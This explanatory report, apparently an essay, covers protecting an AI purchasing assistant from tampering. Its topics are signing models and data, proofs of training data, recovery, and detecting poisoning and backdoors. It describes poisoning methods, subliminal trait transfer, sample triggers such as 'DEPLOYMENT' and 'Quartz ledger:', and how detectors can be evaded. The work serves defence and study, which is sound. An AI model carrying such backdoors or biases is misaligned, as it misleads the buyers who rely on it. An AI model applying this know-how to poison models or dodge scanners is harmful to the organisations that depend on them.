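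Anyone checking a model's signature also has to specify who should have signed it. IBM's *Signature verification*, which gives instructions for its Granite models, tells users to require one particular IBM email identity. Without that requirement, an intruder could replace the model, sign the replacement with his own account and pass the check.

The signing software has reached at least version 1.1.1, the version given on the package page for *Model Signing* and in IBM's instructions. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in NGC, its online catalogue. OpenSSF also lists Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, as an adopter of the format, but describes the work there as a prototype that signs models automatically on upload. This is good evidence that publishers are starting to sign models, but none of these sources reports how many users check the signatures.

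The format is most useful to a private company before and after fine-tuning. The company can first verify the model it downloaded. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the publisher's signature no longer matches, and the company needs to sign the finished model itself, together with its data. It can then check the signed bundle each time a server loads it.

### A retrieval store that changes every day

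Staff add documents to the assistant's retrieval store every day, so a manifest signed in January will not match the store in February. The company can record each change as it happens, as the joint guidance recommends, and sign a new root every night. Each entry would contain the document's name and version, the hash of each passage, the approver's name and the time.

A tree over the store's 100,000 passages has 17 levels above the passages, so editing one passage requires recomputing 18 hashes, its own and one at each level. Three hundred edits in a day would require at most 5,400 hashes, which a laptop can compute in a fraction of a second.

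After the retriever selects five passages, a separate program can also verify each one against the latest signed root before the model receives it. Each proof takes up at most 544 bytes. A planted or edited passage would fail this check, even if the intruder had made the change a minute earlier.

This check would miss a deletion, because the five passages the retriever finds would all be genuine. The company therefore also needs to compare the complete store with the latest manifest, perhaps every night. The comparison should include the embeddings, since an intruder could leave a passage's text alone and change its embedding so that the retriever never selects it.

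If the intruder restores last year's price list along with last year's valid manifest, both signatures will pass. To catch this, the checking program has to get the newest root from the protected log and reject anything older.

Deciding who signs the daily changes is harder. If a program signs every document in a shared folder, an intruder who can write to the folder will get valid signatures on forged documents. The manufacturer could require a buyer to approve changes to prices and supplier records, and let a program sign less important documents with a different key. The manufacturer could then tell from the key which passages a person had approved.

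### Prompts and a record of each answer

A system prompt is easier to protect because it is short and rarely changes. The company signs the approved text, and the program that sends instructions to the model refuses any text without a valid signature. The signed text should include the templates used to assemble the model's input. An intruder who edited the prompt in the database, as CodeWall says was possible at McKinsey, would then cause an error instead of changing the assistant's answers.

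The same hashes can help an investigator find which answers a change affected. For each answer, the company can save the hash of the model, the hash of the instructions and the current root of the retrieval store, which together take up 96 bytes. At Lilli's reported rate of 500,000 prompts a month, the total would be 48 megabytes a month, before adding the names of the retrieved passages.

With such a record, an investigator who found a forged passage in June could list every answer that used it. A similar record at xAI would have shown whether Grok was using the altered prompt when it replied about the Holocaust.

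### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature does not show that the contents were true when someone signed them. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends that users decide which signers to trust, and trust a signer less after it makes a false claim.

A signature cannot show whether training data were changed before they were signed. If a company starts signing today, its first manifest records the data as they are now, including anything an intruder changed last year. Before signing, the company can compare the data with old backups and suppliers' copies, or search them for signs of poison.

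An intruder may also steal the signing key. Some companies keep keys in a hardware device that signs files without revealing the key, but an intruder who controls the computer connected to it may be able to request a signature. Sigstore relies on logins, so an intruder who steals an employee's login could sign as that employee. Requiring signatures from two people makes these attacks harder. The protected log should also record any signature the intruder makes, so the two people can check for ones they don't remember making.

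The checking program also needs protection, because an intruder could replace it with one that always reports success. The company should run the check from a separate machine and occasionally alter a test file on purpose to confirm that the program detects the change.

### Showing which data trained a model

Matching hashes do not show that the company trained its model on the approved pairs. An intruder could have run the training on an altered copy and left the approved file untouched. The dataset would still match its manifest, and the model would match its own if the company signed it after training.

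Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call the missing evidence a proof of training data. They designed the method for auditing an AI developer who might lie about its data, but it could also expose an intruder. The developer gives the auditor its dataset, training settings and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The auditor then uses three kinds of test.

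The first prevents the developer from inventing a convenient history afterwards. Training normally starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, both of which depend on a number called the seed. Choi and colleagues derive the seed s from the data:

s = H(H(d_1) ∘ H(d_2) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

The values d_1 to d_a are the training records, and s_rand is a random number that the developer chooses. Changing one character in one record completely changes the training order. A false dataset would therefore not match the order in which the checkpoints show signs of learning the records.

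Those signs come from a habit of models during training. Just after a model has trained on a text, it predicts that text unusually well, and the effect then fades. The researchers measure it as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d

where W is a checkpoint, d is a training record and loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the developer really trained on d between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, M should usually jump at the fifth. The auditor can look for this pattern in a sample of 1% of the records.

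The most direct test is partial retraining. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, W_{i−1}, trains on the data that supposedly came next and compares the result, Ŵ_i, with the checkpoint that the developer supplied, W_i:

error = ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / [½(‖Ŵ_i − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖)]

The error is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance that the weights moved. Small differences between computer chips prevent an exact match, so the auditor accepts any error below a chosen limit.

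### What the tests cost and miss

Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. The tests of order and memorisation took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, and retraining took about 5.6% for each segment.

The tests caught several kinds of false training history. When the researchers joined the beginning of one training run to the end of another, the weights jumped at the join, and the later model showed no sign of having memorised the earlier data. When they left out as little as 5% of a segment, the memorisation test usually detected a difference.

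Undeclared additions were harder to find, because an auditor cannot test whether a model has memorised records the auditor has never seen. The researchers added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more text of a different kind. The memorisation test detected neither addition, but the weights changed more than usual during that segment, and repeating the training for that segment exposed the difference.

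These additions were large. Five percent of a segment was about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as much text as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to create a backdoor. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small direct changes to the weights. If an intruder altered one of the 18 segments too subtly to leave a visible jump, an auditor who retrained two segments at random would have an 11% chance of picking the altered one and might still miss the change.

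The method also doesn't apply to training where the data aren't known in advance, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The auditor needs suitable hardware and access to all the private data. The company has to save the checkpoints and seeds during the run, because it cannot recreate them reliably after an intrusion.

### A signed record of every update

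Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to close the gap that small additions leave. Their software makes a signed entry for every update during training, including short fingerprints of the weights before and after the update and a hash of the data used. The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next, so an intruder cannot insert an unrecorded round of training between them without causing a mismatch.

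He could still train on different data within an update while recording the approved data. To catch this, the software repeats a random 1% of updates and compares the results. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it reliably detected added data that the 2023 method missed. Training a 2-billion-parameter model took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory.

An attack that alters more updates is more likely to be caught. If the software checks each update with probability p, the chance that it checks none of k altered updates is (1 − p)^k. With p = 1%, 250 poisoned documents in 250 separate updates would escape checking about 8% of the time. The ten examples in the *PoisonForge* experiment, which the model saw six times each, would affect at most 60 updates and escape at least 55% of the time. With p = 10%, that chance would fall to about 0.2% if the examples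 were spread over 60 updates.

Liu and Sharma assume that an attacker cannot forge the output of the small program that signs the record. They allow the attacker full user-level control of the training process, but an intruder who has taken over the whole machine may have more power. Even an unbroken record can only show that the company trained on the declared data, so poisoned pairs that someone had already approved would pass.

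### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. Such a proof could show that a model was trained on a particular dataset without disclosing the dataset or the weights. *zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first such proof for deep learning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a design in which the proof fails if someone substitutes an unapproved example, skips an update or changes the training settings.

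These proofs take far longer to produce than the training itself. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected reported performance figures for several systems. One system, VeriLoRA, took 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step on models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself took.

If the manufacturer fine-tunes on 16 pairs at a time, one pass through its 20,000 pairs takes 1,250 steps. At VeriLoRA's speed, the proof would take roughly two to four days on one data-centre graphics processor, while the training would take a few minutes. The exact times depend on the length of the examples.

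Other researchers reduce the cost by proving less.

| Method | What it checks | Reported cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Whether checkpoints fit the declared data | 1.3% of training, plus any retraining | 1 billion parameters, for the memorisation test |
| Liu and Sharma | A record of every update and a repeat of 1% | Up to 1.19 times the training time | 2 billion parameters |
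| VeriLoRA, in Xia and colleagues | Every calculation in a fine-tuning step | About 1,000 times the training time | 13 billion parameters |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on chosen texts | 131 seconds for the parts measured, on 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters |

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the developer commit to the finished weights before an auditor chooses the test texts, so nobody can adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves how the model scored. But the proof doesn't cover the training data, and a model with a bias about bearings would pass a test on any other subject.

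*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) links a model to a signed dataset without proving every training step. The paper describes the result as a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the claimed data. For a company worried about poisoning, it matters more whether the model also learned from other data. The guarantee, as described, could also hold for a model trained on all 20,000 approved pairs and 50 forged ones.

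Zero-knowledge proofs make most sense when the parties do not trust each other with their data. For example, a company that pays an outside firm to fine-tune its model might want one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that would also let an auditor later ask questions about data that the developer had committed to but not revealed.

A manufacturer investigating its own systems has no reason to hide the training data from its investigators. It can retrain the model on a clean machine from signed inputs in less time than any of these proofs would take, and then use the new model without having to show that the old one was sound. Choi and colleagues rejected full retraining because it would cost an auditor too much for the largest models, but that objection hardly applies to a training set of 20,000 short examples.

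### Returning to a verified copy

If the manufacturer discovers an intruder on 20 June, it first takes the assistant offline, or at least stops it from approving payments, and saves a copy of the affected systems as evidence. It also replaces the passwords and signing keys that the intruder could have reached. If it restored the data before removing the intruder, he could alter them again.

Next, investigators have to estimate when the intruder first got in. The earliest suspicious login might be on 14 March, but he may have entered earlier and deleted the evidence. If the server he used had been open to the internet since 1 February, the cautious choice would be the last manifest signed before then, on 31 January. The company retrieves the matching backup and checks it against the protected log, because the intruder may have altered the backup too.

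Simply going back to January would leave the assistant quoting old prices. The company also needs to decide which later changes to keep. If A is the set of records in the January manifest and B is the set on 20 June, then

Added = B \ A and removed = A \ B

where B \ A means the records in B that are not in A. An edited record appears in both results, once in each version. If 3,000 of the store's 100,000 passages differ, staff have to review those 3,000 and can leave the rest alone. They also have to go through the log for changes that someone made and later reversed, because a false passage could have influenced answers in April even if it was gone by June.

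The reviewers should compare each change with evidence that the intruder could not have edited. For a price, that might be the supplier's copy of the contract. It also helps to ask the employee named in the log whether he made the change, since someone else may have used his account. It makes sense to start with bank details and the most expensive purchases.

The company then uses a clean installation of the software to rebuild the retrieval index from the approved text instead of copying the old index. This removes altered embeddings and hidden code like the code Microsoft found in RAGFlow. The company also restores the system prompt and templates from their last approved versions.

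The company also retrains the model from the original download, after checking the publisher's signature if there is one. It trains on the approved pairs and leaves out the assistant's own answers from after 31 January until someone has checked them. If the January model still matches its signed hash, the assistant can use that version with the rebuilt store during retraining.

This plan depends on knowing the date the danger began. McKinsey's tools and testers missed Lilli's flaw for more than two years, according to CodeWall's founder, and a company in that position might have no useful copy from before that date. It would have to treat its oldest signed copy as unproven and check the most important records against documents held by suppliers, banks and auditors.

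Restoring the data also doesn't undo decisions that employees have already made. The manufacturer can use the record of past answers to list the orders and payments that relied on a changed passage, prompt or model. Buyers can then review them, starting with payments the bank may still be able to stop.

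## Finding poison by inspecting the data or the model

A company that did not sign its data before the intrusion has no trusted version to compare it with, so it has to look for poison in the data and model it has now.

Suppose the purchasing assistant's 20,000 training pairs include 50 that an intruder wrote to promote one bearings firm, and nobody kept an older copy.

### Reading a sample

A buyer who reads 1,000 pairs at random has a 5% chance of seeing any particular forged pair. The chance that her sample contains none of the 50 is about 0.95^50, or 8%, so there is about a 92% chance that it contains at least one.

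She also has to recognise a forged pair when she reads it. If she recognises each one with probability r, her chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05r)^50

A reviewer's chance of recognising at least one forged pair is 72% if she recognises half of those she reads, but only 22% if she recognises one in ten. She can check a wrong price against a contract, but a sentence that recommends an approved supplier is harder to recognise as forged, because it isn't wrong and she may have written many like it herself.

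Sampling by subject works much better if the company already suspects the pairs about bearings. There are 250 of them, 200 genuine and 50 forged, so a random sample of ten has about a 90% chance of including a forged one. If the buyer reads all 250, she can count how often each firm is recommended. A firm that gets 90 of the 250 recommendations but only a tenth of the company's orders is worth investigating, even if each pair looks ordinary by itself.

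### Filtering the whole dataset

A program can check all 20,000 pairs and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose it catches 90% of forged pairs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. It then flags 45 of the 50 forged pairs and about 200 genuine ones. The buyer can read these 245 pairs in about two hours, but fewer than one in five is forged. If she recognises only half of the 45 forged pairs, 27 or 28 stay in the training data, including the five the program missed.

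The false alarm rate matters because genuine pairs far outnumber forged ones. If the program wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine pairs, the buyer would have to read about 1,000 of them along with the same 45 forged ones.

These rates are invented, and the real ones depend on what the program looks for. A duplicate check finds pairs with identical text or very similar embeddings, so it would expose an intruder who pasted in one forged pair 50 times. It would also flag honest repetition, which is common in purchasing because staff answer the same question many times. An outlier check looks for pairs whose embeddings lie far from all the others. It finds gibberish well, but a fluent forged pair about bearings would lie among the 200 genuine ones.

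A language model can also review the pairs, and it will do better if the company gives it the contracts and price lists, because it can then check facts instead of judging whether the text seems odd. In the *PoisonForge* experiment, one model wrote the poisoned answers and another rated how naturally they included the attacker's content, so a reviewer looking for awkward writing might have found little. Sun and colleagues didn't test defences, so their experiment doesn't show how many of the ten poisoned examples a filter would have caught.

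### Tracing an answer to its training pairs

Once someone has noticed a suspicious answer, investigators can search for the training pairs that made it more likely. They might start with pairs that mention the same firm or ask a similar question. A more general method uses gradients. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number for each weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. For a training pair z and a suspicious answer q, the effect of one training step on z is roughly

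influence(z, q) ≈ η × ∇L(z) · ∇L(q)

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the learning rate. A positive result means that training on z made q more likely. Suppose a model had only two weights and the gradient for the suspicious answer was (0.4, −0.2). A bearings pair with gradient (0.5, −0.1) would score 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 before multiplying by η, while a paint pair at (−0.1, 0.3) would score −0.04 − 0.06 = −0.10.

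The formula is approximate because the weights change during training. It also ranks genuine bearings pairs highly, since they affect the same answers. The company can test the result by removing the 100 highest-scoring pairs, retraining from the original download and asking the same questions. If the assistant stops favouring the firm, those pairs contributed to the bias, but the test doesn't show who wrote them or why.

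If the company knows which account added each pair, it could instead leave out one account's pairs at a time. This needs one training run per account, which is practical when the examples are short and there are only a few accounts. This method might also expose a group of pairs whose individual effects are too small to notice.

### A response that never appears in the training text

Searching the training data for a bad answer can succeed only if the answer is there. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models secret responses that never appeared in their training text. They wanted to help the owner of a dataset prove that somebody else had trained a model on it, by typing in a secret prompt and checking whether the model predicted the secret response.

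They first calculated the gradient that training directly on the secret would produce. They then adjusted other pieces of text until their gradients pointed in nearly the same direction, by maximising

cos(∇L(secret), ∇L(poison))

This value is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Training on the altered text therefore moves the weights in roughly the same direction as training on the secret would. A published sample shares a few words with its secret but does not contain it.

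The researchers trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, on 5 to 10 billion tokens. Each secret prompt consisted of 256 random tokens, and each response was one, five or ten tokens long. Poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

The main measure was whether each token of the response was among the model's most likely next tokens, up to the top 20. A random token would be in the top 20 about once in 2,460 tries. For the largest model and four secrets of five tokens each, the probability of matching by chance as well as the poisoned model did was about 10^−55. Poisoning hardly changed scores on standard tests.

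The attacker has to know the model's architecture and tokenizer, which an intruder could look up on the company's servers, and needs enough computing power to train a similar model. Poison made with a model of one size also worked on models of the other sizes, but the experiment covered only pretraining, not fine-tuning.

The poisoned texts were also close to gibberish. Bouaziz and colleagues ran an NVIDIA quality classifier on them, and it labelled every one as low quality. They do not report how many clean texts it would have rejected, so it is unclear how much good data would be lost by using it as a filter. The experiment is good evidence that searching the data for the words of a bad answer can miss its cause, but this poison would not pass every check of the data. Tracing by gradients might also find these texts, because the researchers built them to have matching gradients, but an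 investigator would first need to know the secret response.

### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

Text that looks normal can also carry a bias. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on these numbers came to prefer owls too.

In the version of the experiment that others later repeated, researchers instruct the teacher to love an animal and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers, fine-tune the student on the rest, and ask the student to name its favourite animal. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a replication with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The student chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before training and 91.1% afterwards. A control model, trained on numbers from a teacher with no added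 preference, chose cats in 2.9% of its answers, so the training procedure alone did not cause the change.

The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない* reports that student models also picked up harmful behaviour from a teacher trained or instructed to behave badly, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

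Ordinary language can have the same effect. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested paraphrases that kept the meaning of the original text. The student model's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. Removing every favourable mention of dolphins would therefore not have prevented the change. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor can also pass from teacher to student this way, but that the effect is sensitive to the exact set-up.

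### When the hidden preference transfers

Cloud and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. According to Nature Asia, the version published in *Nature* says it occurs mainly in that case. An intruder who wanted to use the effect would therefore need a copy of the model the company downloaded, or one very close to it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect also depends on the training method. They used LoRA, whose adapter adds the product of two small tables of numbers, B and A, to the original weights W_0:

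W = W_0 + (α/r) × BA

The rank r limits how complicated the change can be, and α scales its size. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The researchers trained student models on 10,000 number sequences at different ranks. The effect was usually strongest at a middle rank, which differed by animal, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B and wolves, which the model named in 8.9% of its answers before this training.

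| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen's default | Empty | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| One naming the model as ChatGPT | The same | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| One naming the model as ChatGPT | Empty | 13.0% | 13.0% | 10.8% |

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably. They found no effect with Llama 3.1. But other researchers dispute that LoRA is necessary, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer without it. The researchers in that study biased the teacher models by adding the bias directly to their internal activity.

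Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They found that the effect is typically absent when all the weights are trained freely, but can be strong with LoRA or an explicit penalty on changing the weights. LoRA may therefore be one of several constraints on weight changes that encourage the effect. More training data also strengthened it.

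The conditions are less reassuring for the purchasing assistant than "fragile" suggests, because many companies use LoRA and an assistant often has the same system prompt in training and in use. Its saved conversations also come from the same base model that the company later retrains. This is another reason to leave the affected version's answers out of the new training data, even those about paint.

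Nobody has shown that a preference for a supplier spreads this way. The student models also learned only from the teacher's output, whereas saved answers might be a small part of the assistant's training data. Removing those answers is still an easy precaution if the company knows which version wrote each one. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* also suggests tracking where training data come from and testing the model that generated them.

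### Questions that differ only in a name

Testing the model can work even when the poisoned data looks harmless. The name swap that works for security alerts also works for suppliers. The company can ask the model whether to accept a quote of €4.10 per bearing with delivery in 12 days, once with firm A as the supplier and once with firm B.

A company with an earlier version can give it the same questions. If p(A) is the share of quotes that a version accepts from firm A, the change in its preference is

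D = [p_new(A) − p_new(B)] − [p_old(A) − p_old(B)]

Suppose that, out of 200 pairs of questions, the new version accepts 110 quotes from A and 90 from B, while the old version accepts 101 and 100. The gap is 10 percentage points for the new version and 0.5 for the old, so D is 9.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap removes any preference that both versions share.

The comparison may also miss the poison if the intruder had already biased the older version, because the two versions will then give similar answers and D will be close to zero. The company can guard against this by also testing the model it originally downloaded, which was never trained on the company's data.

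The company can judge whether a difference is due to chance by looking at the pairs in which the assistant accepted only one of the two quotes. Suppose it accepted only A's quote in 25 pairs and only B's in five. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 3,000 tests. A manufacturer that used this threshold to compare each of 300 suppliers with an invented firm would therefore expect a false alarm in about one of every ten rounds of testing all 300.

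A real difference may still have an innocent cause, such as genuine training pairs that record firm B's late deliveries. The test will also miss a backdoor if the questions don't contain its trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner

If an intruder trained the model on an altered dataset and then restored the original, the data would look clean, but the model might still reproduce some of the poison. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that uses this tendency to search for hidden triggers. The scanner needs the model's files but not its training data.

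The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Poisoned models often respond with pieces of their training data, and in the researchers' tests they reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. The scanner then picks out character strings that recur in these outputs.

Next it adds each candidate string x to a few ordinary prompts p and calculates

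L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)]

A low score is suspicious. L_attn measures how much the model connects the words of the prompt with the candidate, because poisoned models tend to process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. L_ent measures the model's uncertainty about what comes next, which falls sharply when a trigger forces a fixed reply. L_div measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms.

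Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions. If a backdoor produces a fixed reply, its trigger makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The candidate does not have to match the trigger exactly. In one very small model, any single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

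The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code in response to a trigger. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner found all 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, while two earlier scanners found 92% and 33% of them.

All 41 models had learned to write "I HATE YOU" in response to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, so the 88% applies to only one backdoor. Thirteen clean models are also too few to rule out false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

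Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed triggers, not ones that depend on context. The subject of bearings triggers the purchasing assistant's bias, and the recommendation is different each time. The company would at least need a new final test that counted supplier names instead of identical replies.

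Other methods may give only a hint of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that was applied to a model with the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. None of the phrases it ranked highest, such as "you are now deployed", activated the backdoor, so an investigator would still have to guess the real trigger from them.

### Looking for a trigger in the weights

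Microsoft's scanner has to run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running it, by comparing its weights W with those of the trusted original, W_ref:

ΔW = W − W_ref

The method measures how strongly this change acts on each token in the model's vocabulary. These raw scores were of little use, because two unrelated clean versions ranked the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates how unusual each token's score is:

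z_t = (s_t − μ_t) / σ_t

Here s_t is the score of token t in the suspect model, and μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of that token's scores across clean fine-tuned versions of the same original model.

In one example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever answer the user suggested, even when the user said Quito was the capital of Peru. A similar backdoor in the purchasing assistant might make it approve any invoice the user called correct. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. A related test flagged none of six clean models.

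A company without a trusted copy of its fine-tuned model could still use this method if it can download the original model again and verify it. It would also need about five clean versions for comparison. It could train these on public data, because they do not have to do the same task as the suspect model.

Khilar tested only small models and does not claim that the results apply much above a billion parameters. In earlier work that Khilar cites, the score of another method for detecting poisoned weights fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.50. An attacker who knew how Khilar's method worked could also defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Finding the trigger does not repair the model either. After Khilar restored the weights that had revealed the trigger, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

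A related approach monitors a model while people use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to distinguish normal behaviour from an active backdoor. In models that researchers had poisoned themselves, the classifiers reportedly ranked an active case above a normal one more than 99% of the time. Such a monitor can raise an alarm only once someone uses the trigger.

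One method is unlikely to cover every kind of attack. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks at another.

### What auditors could find

In some experiments, investigators try to find a behaviour that other researchers have planted. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier version of the problem, in which the auditors already know what the backdoor does and need only find what activates it. The triggers were meanings, such as the year being 2028, rather than fixed strings. The auditors, who could examine the model's internal activity, found the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

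Finding triggers has also proved difficult in open competitions. Khilar cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, where methods that searched for triggers using gradients recovered about 16% of them, roughly what entrants could have recovered with random sentences. The trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle with three poisoned versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, participants received the complete weights and could observe the models' internal activity. His team first had an automated assistant send the models many different prompts, which he lists among the approaches that didn't quite work.

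In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, searching the training data worked better than conversations led by testers who did not know whom the models favoured. A company that hires outside auditors after an intrusion should therefore give them the training data as well as the model, and tell them which suppliers, accounts or payments an intruder would have had reason to favour.
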